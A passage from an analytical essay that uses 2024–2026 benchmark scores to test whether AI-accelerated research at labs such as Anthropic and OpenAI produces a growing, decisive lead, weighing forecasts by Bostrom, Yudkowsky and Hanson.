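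Companies have changed their thresholds as well. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and in the process replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with one that is harder to double. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions went from simple statements to more specific ones. Greater detail can make a threshold fairer, and February's wording was open to misreading. But Anthropic writes the definition, judges whether the threshold has been met, and must do demanding security work if it has. OpenAI has even more reason to interpret its Critical level narrowly, because reaching it could stop development.

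Much of the sceptic's charge against the forecasters fails because they set their conditions years before there was any evidence to explain away. In 1965, Good required a machine better than people at every intellectual activity. In 2008, Yudkowsky refused to count better tools as recursive self-improvement, and in 2014 Bostrom defined the crossover. None of them was trying to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were still close in 2026, and someone who says today that assistance isn't enough is repeating their original position.

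This defence works better for some readings than for others. Yudkowsky thought that a system much less capable than Good's machine could start the process, so a defender can't cite Yudkowsky for the urgency of the forecast and then insist on Good's condition when the outcome fails to appear. Bostrom paired his crossover with a prediction that growth would outpace the rising difficulty of research. Several years of steady progress after AI had clearly passed the crossover would count against that prediction, even if AI had not yet replaced every researcher.

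Another weakness of the explosion reading is that the forecast no longer predicts runaway progress in AI research, because the trigger already assumes it. The only claim left to test is that the gains will stay with one project. That claim is still substantial, and Hanson disputed it, but it is much narrower than the claim that self-improving AI will lead to a decisive lead. This reading also gives little warning, because the outcome might be weeks away by the time anyone could confirm the trigger.

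Changing definitions can help sceptics too. When an executive calls AI assistance "recursive self-improvement", sceptics can more easily argue that the trigger has occurred and nothing dramatic followed. That argument refutes only a forecast that assistance would be enough to cause dramatic change, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky made that forecast.

### Fixing a threshold in advance

A forecaster could avoid this dispute by predicting, for example, that if one developer's models improve for a full year at four times their average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the pace would fall by more than half without AI, that developer will be at least a year ahead of every rival within the next two years. The numbers are arbitrary, but the forecast can be proved wrong. Its baseline dates are also fixed, so a later acceleration can't change what counts as normal.

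The threshold has to be large compared with the measurement error. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3, so people can argue about whether a threshold of 2 has been met, as they are doing now. A threshold of 4 would be much clearer, but a clear result would come later. The higher threshold may be acceptable for testing a forecast, but it is a poor choice for a safety policy, because a company would do better to act on an ambiguous result near 2 than to wait for certainty.

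The forecaster would also need a measure that still works years later. Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to saturation, and an index built from them could show a slowdown only because its questions had become too easy. Evaluators could add harder tests and rerun older models on them, as long as developers kept those models available. Naming a second measure in advance would help, because OpenAI's loss and capability scores currently lead to very different conclusions about the same company.

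Showing that AI was the cause would be harder. A laboratory could give randomly chosen research teams its newest model a month or two before the others and compare their results. This avoids asking anyone to work without AI, which METR found many developers were no longer willing to do. But discoveries spread between teams, and the benefit of a good idea may not appear until the next large training run, so the experiment would probably underestimate AI's contribution.

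Someone outside the company would have to judge the result, and would need access to its unreleased models and its staffing and computing records. OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. METR has had much of the necessary access at Anthropic, but because of redactions, nobody else can check most of its reasoning. A developer and an evaluator could agree beforehand on a few numbers, such as the change in pace and the estimated pace without AI, that the evaluator would publish whatever the results, while commercially sensitive details stayed private.

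## How close have the leading developers stayed?

The forecasts predict that one developer will pull far ahead of the rest. Public test scores run from 2023, when AI was little help with research, through 2026, when agents were writing most of the code at Anthropic. Over that time, the gap between the leading developers has not widened for long. Anthropic opened a five-point lead on the ECI in November 2026, but OpenAI had a slightly larger lead in April and lost it in less than seven weeks.

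### Three ways to measure a lead

One way to measure a lead is to count the months until a rival matches the leading model. This count is close to the lag in Bostrom's argument, but nobody can know it until the rival has caught up.

Once two models have been tested, the gap between them can be measured in points on a capability index. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Most people don't know how much improvement a point represents, so it also helps to divide the gap by the rate at which the best models used to improve. This gives the lead in months of progress at the old pace.

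The three measures can give very different results. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7, and the best competing model, from Google, scored 135.2. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the 7.5-point gap equaled 15 months of progress at that pace. Google passed o1 after three and a half months because it had also learned to build reasoning models and could make the same jump.

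A tiny difference in scores can greatly change the count of months until a rival catches up. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025, and twelve weeks later xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.91, a difference well within the margin of error. The lead was three months if Grok 4 counts as catching up, but seven on a strict count, because no other company matched o3 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

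### The gaps from 2024 to August 2026

The table shows how many points each developer's best public model was behind the leader's on the ECI. It uses a single set of scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Developer | June 2024 | Dec 2024 | June 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mid-Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 | Leader | Leader | Leader | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | Leader | 8.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 | Leader |
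| Google | 2.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Best Chinese developer | 4.7 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| xAI | No score | 11.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 7.4 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 22.0 | 7.3 |

The largest lead over second place in the table is o1's, from before Anthropic had released even an early version of Claude Code. The leading company's average lead at the end of each quarter was 3.2 points in 2024, 2.2 in 2025 and 2.2 in the first half of 2026. If agents were helping one company pull away from the others, the average should have been rising.

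All six developers were also unusually close together by August 2026, within 7.3 points of one another. Much of the change came from Meta. In March 2026, after a year without a stronger release, its best model was 25 points behind the leader. In April it released Muse Spark, which cut the gap to 6 points. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, so Meta made up well over a year of progress with one model.

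Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

OpenAI had the top score from September 2024 until June 2026, except for two periods totaling 39 days when Google led. None of OpenAI's models held first place for nearly that long. For most of those 21 months, at least one other company was within about four points of OpenAI, or three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

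### First place in autumn 2026

Since September, the ranking of the leading developers has varied by week and by index. The Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests and gives more weight than the ECI to work such as office tasks and scientific computing.

| When | First on the ECI | First on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
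| Late October | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), tied | Claude Opus 5.5, then Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.2 |

In September the two indexes ranked GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in opposite order. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra two points ahead on the ECI, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind. Part of the reason may be that the indexes test different mixes of subjects. On software engineering alone, Lee scored Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. That score may matter more to a company that wants AI to speed up its research.

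Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and Astra had both scored 169 on the ECI by 23 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Six weeks earlier, Google's newest model had scored only 157, so a single release cut the company's gap to the leader from 12 points to 3. Since February it had been releasing models from its cheaper Flash line, so the earlier gap probably reflected its release schedule more than its research.

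Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but "just one data point". Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or ten months at the pace of models without reasoning. The lead is unlikely to be a measurement error. Epoch AI's newest method gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, though Astra scores only three points higher.

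OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on the ECI, so OpenAI has probably closed some of the gap. It also closed part of the gap on the Intelligence Index, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2 and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, although they thought it bad at software engineering.

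First place on the Intelligence Index passed from Anthropic to Google and back in about two weeks. The lead had also changed hands earlier. In January, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48 on the same index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic took first place in February with Claude Opus 4.6, and Google soon overtook it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

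No one company leads at everything. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of its index on 27 October, five companies split the top scores on its nine tests. Anthropic led on four, OpenAI on two, and Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot on one each.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders but have never passed them. Epoch AI finds that every model to top the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was near the low end, as OpenAI had passed its score about four and a half months earlier. It scored a fraction of a point higher than any model Google had released by mid-August. The best models from xAI and Meta at that time were about six months behind.

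Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, but the change is too small to show that the gap is growing. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the same gap is four months by one measure and over eight by another.

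The gap is wider on other tests. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind. On the Intelligence Index, the gap went from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in October. The 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, and the best models available to download were 26 points behind.

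People who compare the models' answers see much less difference. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reports ratings from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. It uses a system like the one for chess players, in which a lead of d points implies a winning probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 Anthropic had a vote-based rating of 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. These ratings imply that Anthropic's model would beat OpenAI's in about 53% of votes and DeepSeek's, rated 1,424, in about 61%. But on the ECI that month, xAI was more than six points behind OpenAI. Voters mostly see answers to fairly ordinary questions, and a model can be much better at day-long research tasks without answering ordinary questions noticeably better.

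### Anthropic's rise

Only Anthropic shows a trend that could lead to a growing gap. Public scores show almost the same speed-up as the 1.9-fold increase METR found on the company's internal index. The table compares each company's best models at the start and end of two periods and gives the average gain in ECI points per year.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 to summer or early autumn 2025 | 13 | 17 |
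| From then until autumn 2026 | 24 | 18 |

These figures are rough because they depend on which models start and end each period. If Anthropic's second period ends with Fable 5 in June, its recent pace is 22 points a year, still about 1.7 times its earlier pace. OpenAI's pace hardly changed.

For most of this time, Anthropic's faster progress narrowed its gap with OpenAI, because Anthropic started behind. It was 5.1 points behind at the end of 2025 and 5.8 behind in late April, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 put Anthropic 0.8 points ahead in June. The companies were level in October, and Anthropic led by 5 points in November. Only the change from October to November looks like one company pulling away, and GPT-6.2 Astra has probably reduced that lead.

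If both companies kept to their recent pace, Anthropic would gain another six or seven points on OpenAI each year. Its lead would grow from five points to about 12 by the end of 2027, equal to nearly six months of Anthropic's progress. That would be the largest gap since GPT-4 had no close competitor. Public results don't show such a gap yet, and one or two strong releases from OpenAI or Google would be enough to make the projection wrong.

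Fable 5.2's score of 174 is also only a mild outlier. Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading reasoning models up to June 2026. For Fable 5.2's release date, the line predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. If the trend has not changed, there was about a one-in-twenty chance of a score of 174 or higher. A second model well above the line would be much stronger evidence of a break in the trend.

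### What public scores miss

Public scores leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, yet in late April the company was almost six points behind OpenAI on public ECI scores. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which includes Mythos Preview, Anthropic was three points ahead of GPT-5.5 that month. OpenAI and Google also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can compare them all by date. The true gap in any month could be several points wider or narrower than the public one, or a different company could be ahead.

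The version of a model that customers get may also be weaker at AI research than the one the developer uses internally. For example, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research.

The models are also hard to compare because developers let users choose how much computation a model uses on a task. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, this choice changed Claude Opus 5.5's score by 23 points.

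| Model and effort setting | Cost per task | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $10.04 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $6.24 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | $1.27 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | $0.98 | 35 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by one point with no limit on spending, but OpenAI led by 20 points at around a dollar a task. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and is the most expensive of the 73 models compared. The price may not matter for a hard problem that only the best model can solve. But a laboratory that wants to run thousands of agents on a limited number of chips could get more research out of a cheaper model that scores a few points lower.

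Tests that have become too easy make all developers look close. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test in September for this reason. It also now uses only the 40 hardest questions of a physics test, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 every time.

That is one explanation for the jump in the open-weight gap from 3 points to 12. If it is right, most of the gap already existed but didn't show up on the old tests. But the new version also relies more on private questions, which developers can't train on, and some open-weight models may have scored well on the old tests because they had been trained on similar questions. Artificial Analysis replaced or revised more than half of its tests at once, so the totals aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

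Epoch AI also revises ECI scores after a model comes out. It had raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169 by late October, and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. These revisions are about as large as most gaps between first and second place since 2024. They mostly raised both models together, so they affect a comparison between two models less than they affect a comparison with an old trend line.

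## What does the closeness of rivals show if the trigger is partly met?

Close rivals are evidence against the forecast of a decisive lead only if they would be surprising if the forecast were true. They would be very surprising if the trigger had occurred some time ago, but not surprising at all if it hadn't occurred yet. Their value as evidence can therefore range from strong to almost none, depending on how the trigger is interpreted.

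### An illustrative calculation

Suppose rivals have a probability of 0.1 of staying close if the forecast is right and the trigger has occurred, and 0.8 otherwise. The second figure is below 1 because companies also fall behind for ordinary reasons, as Meta did for a year. These numbers are invented to show how the inference works. If q is the probability that the trigger has occurred, then

probability of close rivals if the forecast is right = 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q)

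If the forecast is wrong, the probability of close rivals is 0.8 whatever q is. If the forecast is right and there is a 20% chance that the trigger has occurred, the formula gives 0.66, so close rivals are evidence against the forecast with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1. With an 80% chance, the formula gives 0.24 and the ratio is about 3.3 to 1. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the forecast would drop to 45% in the first case and 23% in the second.

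The next table applies the formula to the four readings. The chances in the second column are rough guesses consistent with the evidence on each reading.

| Reading | Assumed chance that the trigger has occurred | Odds against the forecast | Confidence in the forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 95% | 5.9 to 1 | 14% |
| Crossover | 30% | 1.4 to 1 | 42% |
| Explosion | 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 49% |
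| Full automation | 2% | 1.02 to 1 | Just under 50% |

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky forecast a decisive lead from AI assistance alone, so the top row is weaker evidence against their forecasts than it appears. On the crossover reading, which has the best support in Bostrom's text, close rivals are a mild reason to doubt the forecast of a decisive lead.

By the same calculation, someone who is sure the forecast is right, and who gave the trigger an 80% chance of having occurred, should lower that to 33% after learning that rivals are still close. This is ordinary reasoning and not an excuse, but the same person can't then warn that the trigger has very probably occurred.

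The figure of 0.1 fits Yudkowsky's forecast of a takeoff lasting weeks or hours. It is too low for Bostrom, who thought a takeoff of months or years could happen with or without one project getting far ahead. If the figure is 0.5, close rivals favour rejecting the forecast by only 1.6 to 1, even if the trigger has certainly occurred. Defenders of the forecast have several reasons for preferring a higher figure, some of which require them to concede more than others.

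### How much should a lead have widened?

The forecast could also be graded, so that a laboratory that gets more research out of its AI than its rivals do should gain on them in proportion, well before any explosion. None of the original forecasters put it this way, but it follows from Bostrom's formula if the gains stay inside the laboratory, and it is a prediction about the present.

If one laboratory doubles its pace for a year while the others don't speed up, it makes progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, while they make 12 months' worth, so it gains 12 months on them. If rivals also speed up, the gain depends on when they do. The table shows where a leader that starts six months ahead stands a year after its pace doubles.

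| What happens | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | How long ago the leader passed the rival's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18 | 9 months |
| The rival doubles its pace six months after the leader | 12 | 6 months |
| Both double their pace on the same day | 6 | 3 months |

In the third row, the rival follows the leader's path six months later, so the gap in time stays the same while the gap in capability doubles. We should expect this if each company speeds up once its own agents become good enough. In the last row, the gap in capability stays the same and the rival needs only half as long to cover it, as might happen if everyone could buy the same new agents at once.

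At the end of 2025, Anthropic was about 5 points behind OpenAI on the ECI. On 9 November 2026 it was 5 points ahead, but by 26 November the two may have been level. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the companies, gave each a model score of 174. Anthropic had therefore gained about 10 points on OpenAI by 9 November, but only about 5 by late November if the two were level. At Anthropic's old pace of 13 points a year, those gains equal about nine months and a little under five months of progress.

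So the leading pair are close partly because a faster company drew level with a slower one. Scores from a single date can't show whether rivals are improving at the same rate or one is passing the other. Anthropic's gain was still less than the 12 months that the graded forecast predicts for a laboratory speeding up alone, because OpenAI had also sped up in 2024. OpenAI's scores had risen by about 18 points a year since then, compared with Anthropic's recent 24. That 6-point annual difference is close to what Anthropic had gained by late November.

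The 2024 acceleration is a better example of one company doubling its pace alone. OpenAI overtook Anthropic that year and stayed ahead until June 2026. By then, as nostalgebraist observed, Anthropic's pace had doubled too.

AI's part in the recent gain is probably too small to see in the gaps between rivals. METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI by October 2026, but much less in late 2025. If AI's contribution rose steadily over the year from nothing to 80% of the extra pace, it averaged 40%. That would have added about five months of progress at the old pace, or 5 points on the ECI, to Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, but only if their own agents hadn't helped them. Google cut its gap to the leader by 9 points with a single release in October, so differences in release dates could easily hide an effect of this size.

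### Close rivals in *AI 2027*

Some forecasters expected rivals to be close at this stage. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind in late 2025. In early 2026, AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, a larger gain than its competitors get. Several public models, one of them open-weight, still match OpenBrain's previously released model.

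Rivals who look close on the calendar can be very far behind in ability once progress is fast enough. The calendar gap hardly changes even after OpenBrain automates coding. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release models that come close to the one OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind. But OpenBrain's algorithmic progress rose from 3 times the normal pace in January to 4 times in March and 10 times in June. If each pace lasts until the next, those six months contain 28 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A Chinese rival that has stolen one of OpenBrain's models is only two months behind in August, but at between 10 and 25 times the normal pace, two months contain 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

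The real companies are closer than the fictional ones, though. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic is now 2 to 3 times as fast as before. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a model good enough to triple its progress in January 2027. It keeps the model from the public, and no American competitor comes near it for six months. OpenBrain also leads throughout the scenario, while the real lead has changed hands repeatedly. These differences are weak evidence against a single front-runner. They are weaker evidence against the scenario's central claim, because OpenBrain's lead grows mostly after March 2027, when AI takes over coding completely.

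### Simultaneous arrival

Even though the trigger has occurred, rivals might still be close because they all reached it at about the same time, so none had long to use a head start. By mid-2026, AI wrote most of the new code at both Anthropic and Google, and agents at OpenAI were running for more hours than people worked.

Whether this makes the forecast defensible depends on what happens next. In her summary of Bostrom's argument, Grace notes that if a takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader might be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. That gap can open late. Suppose, for example, that two companies follow the same path a month apart, and that capability is inversely proportional to the time left before an explosion.

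| Time left before the leader's explosion | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.08 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 2 times |
| 1 week | 5.3 times |
| 1 day | 31 times |

Real progress would hit limits before the last row or soon after it. Still, on a path like this, how close rivals are a year before the explosion is almost no evidence of how close they will be the day before it. So one can defend the explosion reading by appealing to simultaneous arrival, without conceding that gains spread. That defense doesn't work for a version in which AI assistance doubles the pace but doesn't increase it further, because companies that double their pace within weeks of each other will stay close.

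The companies may also have arrived together because they buy similar chips, read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so a good deal of knowledge was spreading before any of them had useful agents. Gains made after the trigger could still stay private. However, a recent disclosure suggests that matching a rival's progress takes fairly little computing power. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that many took far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 40 times 10²⁶ operations to train its first research model.

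If McCandlish is right, Anthropic's progress in 2026 came more from its methods than from enormous training runs. A method is easier to keep secret than a data centre. But a departing employee can take it to a rival, and the scenario itself notes that many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

### Too little time

A second defence is that the gains have not had time to accumulate. METR thinks AI had become the main cause of Anthropic's faster pace by October 2026, less than two months before the latest comparisons with OpenAI. A better training method may take months to reach a released model. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and anyone who takes it seriously would expect most of the gap between the companies to open later.

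People who use this defence don't have to give up any claim about where the gains go. It currently works well for the crossover reading, but it won't for long. It also fits badly with the fastest forecasts, because if the trigger occurred in 2025 and a takeoff lasts weeks, a year is more than enough time.

A defender of Bostrom's forecast could reply that the trigger has occurred but the takeoff is slow. That would mean abandoning most of the forecast, because he expected a decisive lead only if the takeoff was short compared with the lag between projects. The forecast could still come true, but only if progress soon speeds up far more than it has so far.

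### Unreleased models

Unreleased models may also obscure the real gap between rivals. The loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Fable 5.2 on capability. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November.

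The two curves can't show which company is ahead, because each company tests on its own code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out. The companies also have more computing power to run their models than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that they have something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users. A company could therefore have a research advantage that no test of its public models would reveal.

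A large hidden lead would fully save the forecast without conceding that gains spread, but the evidence so far allows only a moderate one. If Anthropic's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, it is about 6 points ahead at the company's recent pace. Its hidden lead over OpenAI would be smaller, because OpenAI has unreleased models too. METR saw scores for Anthropic's internal models and found that the pace had doubled, which is far from a runaway process. METR would have missed a sharper acceleration in November, because its visit ended on 29 October.

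Pauses also make the public record harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI had also disclosed a two-week pause in August, in reinforcement learning on its latest models, while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI was ahead on the ECI in early September, so Anthropic may have caught up partly because OpenAI paused. In that case, the catch-up would be weak evidence of how far OpenAI's agents could have taken the company.

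### Agents for sale

The last defence is that laboratories sell their rivals the same agents that speed up research, so much of the benefit goes to competitors. Anyone who makes this defence concedes the point at issue, that AI is improving AI.

Hanson made this objection in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. If better software makes it easier to write more software, and this helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project, the project gains little on the rest of the world. He added that successful innovators usually sell access to what they make. A project could isolate itself to stop others building on its gains, but it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow.

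Anthropic and OpenAI would probably now find it hard to pay for their computing power if they kept their best agents to themselves. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion and its commitments to spend on computing power at $895 billion. For OpenAI, the figures are about $70 billion and $750 billion.

But a laboratory can sell agents and still keep part of the advantage. Mink argues that a laboratory's own researchers get new models first, have time to learn how to assign work to them, and can afford to run them on a scale few customers could match. OpenAI's figures on its agents don't show how large this advantage is or whether it compounds. Anthropic evidently thinks it can keep some of its gains to itself, since it limited Fable 5's research abilities and redacted much of METR's evidence.

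How much a lead can widen depends on how long rivals wait for agents as good as the leader's. A rival that can buy them three months after the leader's staff get them will speed up three months later, so the lead stays the same in calendar time, as in the third row of the earlier table. If the leader never sells its best research agents and the rival can't build its own, only the leader speeds up. Grace doubted that companies would agonize over whether to sell or hoard their best agents, because one choice would be obviously better in the circumstances. Selling is obviously better today, but that might change if an hour of an agent's time became worth more in the laboratory's own research than any customer would pay.

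### Partly refuted or not yet tested?

On METR's central estimates, AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's current pace. With a contribution that large, critics of the forecast can reasonably ask where Anthropic's lead is. Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to stay with the AI that made them because they would be hard to transfer. If that were true of today's systems, Anthropic should be pulling ahead of its rivals, but it was level with OpenAI in late November, if Parekh's scores are right. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models also disappeared once others had learned to train them. In his 2014 review, Hanson asked what could let one project innovate so much faster than everyone else when the others were already trying as hard as they could. Nobody has yet pointed to a project in this industry that did so for two years.

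The argument from close rivals challenges the premise that gains stay inside one project, so it applies whether or not the trigger has fully occurred. Its weakness is that outsiders don't know how much AI has sped up OpenAI and Google. If each company's own agents helped it about as much, close rivals show that several companies can build the same thing at once, not that one company's gains leaked to the rest. Anthropic has also gained on OpenAI since late 2025, which is the direction the graded forecast predicts.

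Defenders can answer that close rivals in 2026 are no evidence against a decisive lead, because the forecast has not really been tested. People still choose what the laboratories work on, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect one project to pull ahead before the crossover. Even under the graded version, the expected effect so far is only about 5 points, which a single release can hide. On an explosive path, two companies a month apart would look almost equal until the last few months. By the same reasoning, though, Anthropic's rise in 2026 is not much evidence for a decisive lead.

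The critics are right that AI assistance can do a great deal of a laboratory's research without giving that laboratory a growing lead, and a forecaster who expected otherwise should have changed their mind by now. The record is much weaker evidence about what would happen after the crossover, and almost no evidence about an explosion. It does suggest that later gains are somewhat less likely to stay with one laboratory, since laboratories would still have reasons to sell agents, and methods could still spread, when AI first does most of the work. But a company with far better research agents would have stronger reasons to keep them to itself, so the present pattern of sharing may be a poor guide.

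### What to watch in 2027

Close rivals could soon become much stronger evidence against the forecast. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If an evaluator confirmed that AI was driving most of Anthropic's progress, the chance that the crossover had occurred might rise from the 30% assumed earlier to 95%. On the same illustrative numbers, close rivals would then favour rejecting the forecast by 5.9 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1.

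The strongest support for the forecast would be a lead that grows faster than present trends imply. If both companies kept up their recent pace, Anthropic would be at most about 12 points ahead of OpenAI at the end of 2027. A 20-point lead that lasted through new releases from OpenAI and Google would be hard to explain without some compounding. The evidence would be stronger if the leader had stopped selling its best research agents and its rivals had then fallen further behind.

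In the opposite result, a laboratory would pass the crossover, stay past it for most of a year, and still have two competitors within a few months and a few points of it. Even stronger evidence for Hanson's side would be a company that keeps up by buying research agents, without building outstanding ones of its own. xAI or Meta might be such a company, but neither has disclosed enough about how it does research to tell. If OpenAI or Google suddenly sped up soon after Anthropic released a much better agent, that would also suggest that the gains were spreading, provided that their own agents had not improved at the same time.

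If every leading company speeds up at once, observers will need to measure the gap between them in capability as well as in months. At ten times the ordinary pace, a steady three-month lag would be less reassuring, because it would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Both measures need tests that cover unreleased models. Kaplan has offered to work with other laboratories on shared measures, and an outside evaluator could measure the loss of each company's newest base model on the same hidden text. Because that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, the evaluator would also have to test the finished models on a common set of hard research tasks, and publish when each company's staff first had access to its model.
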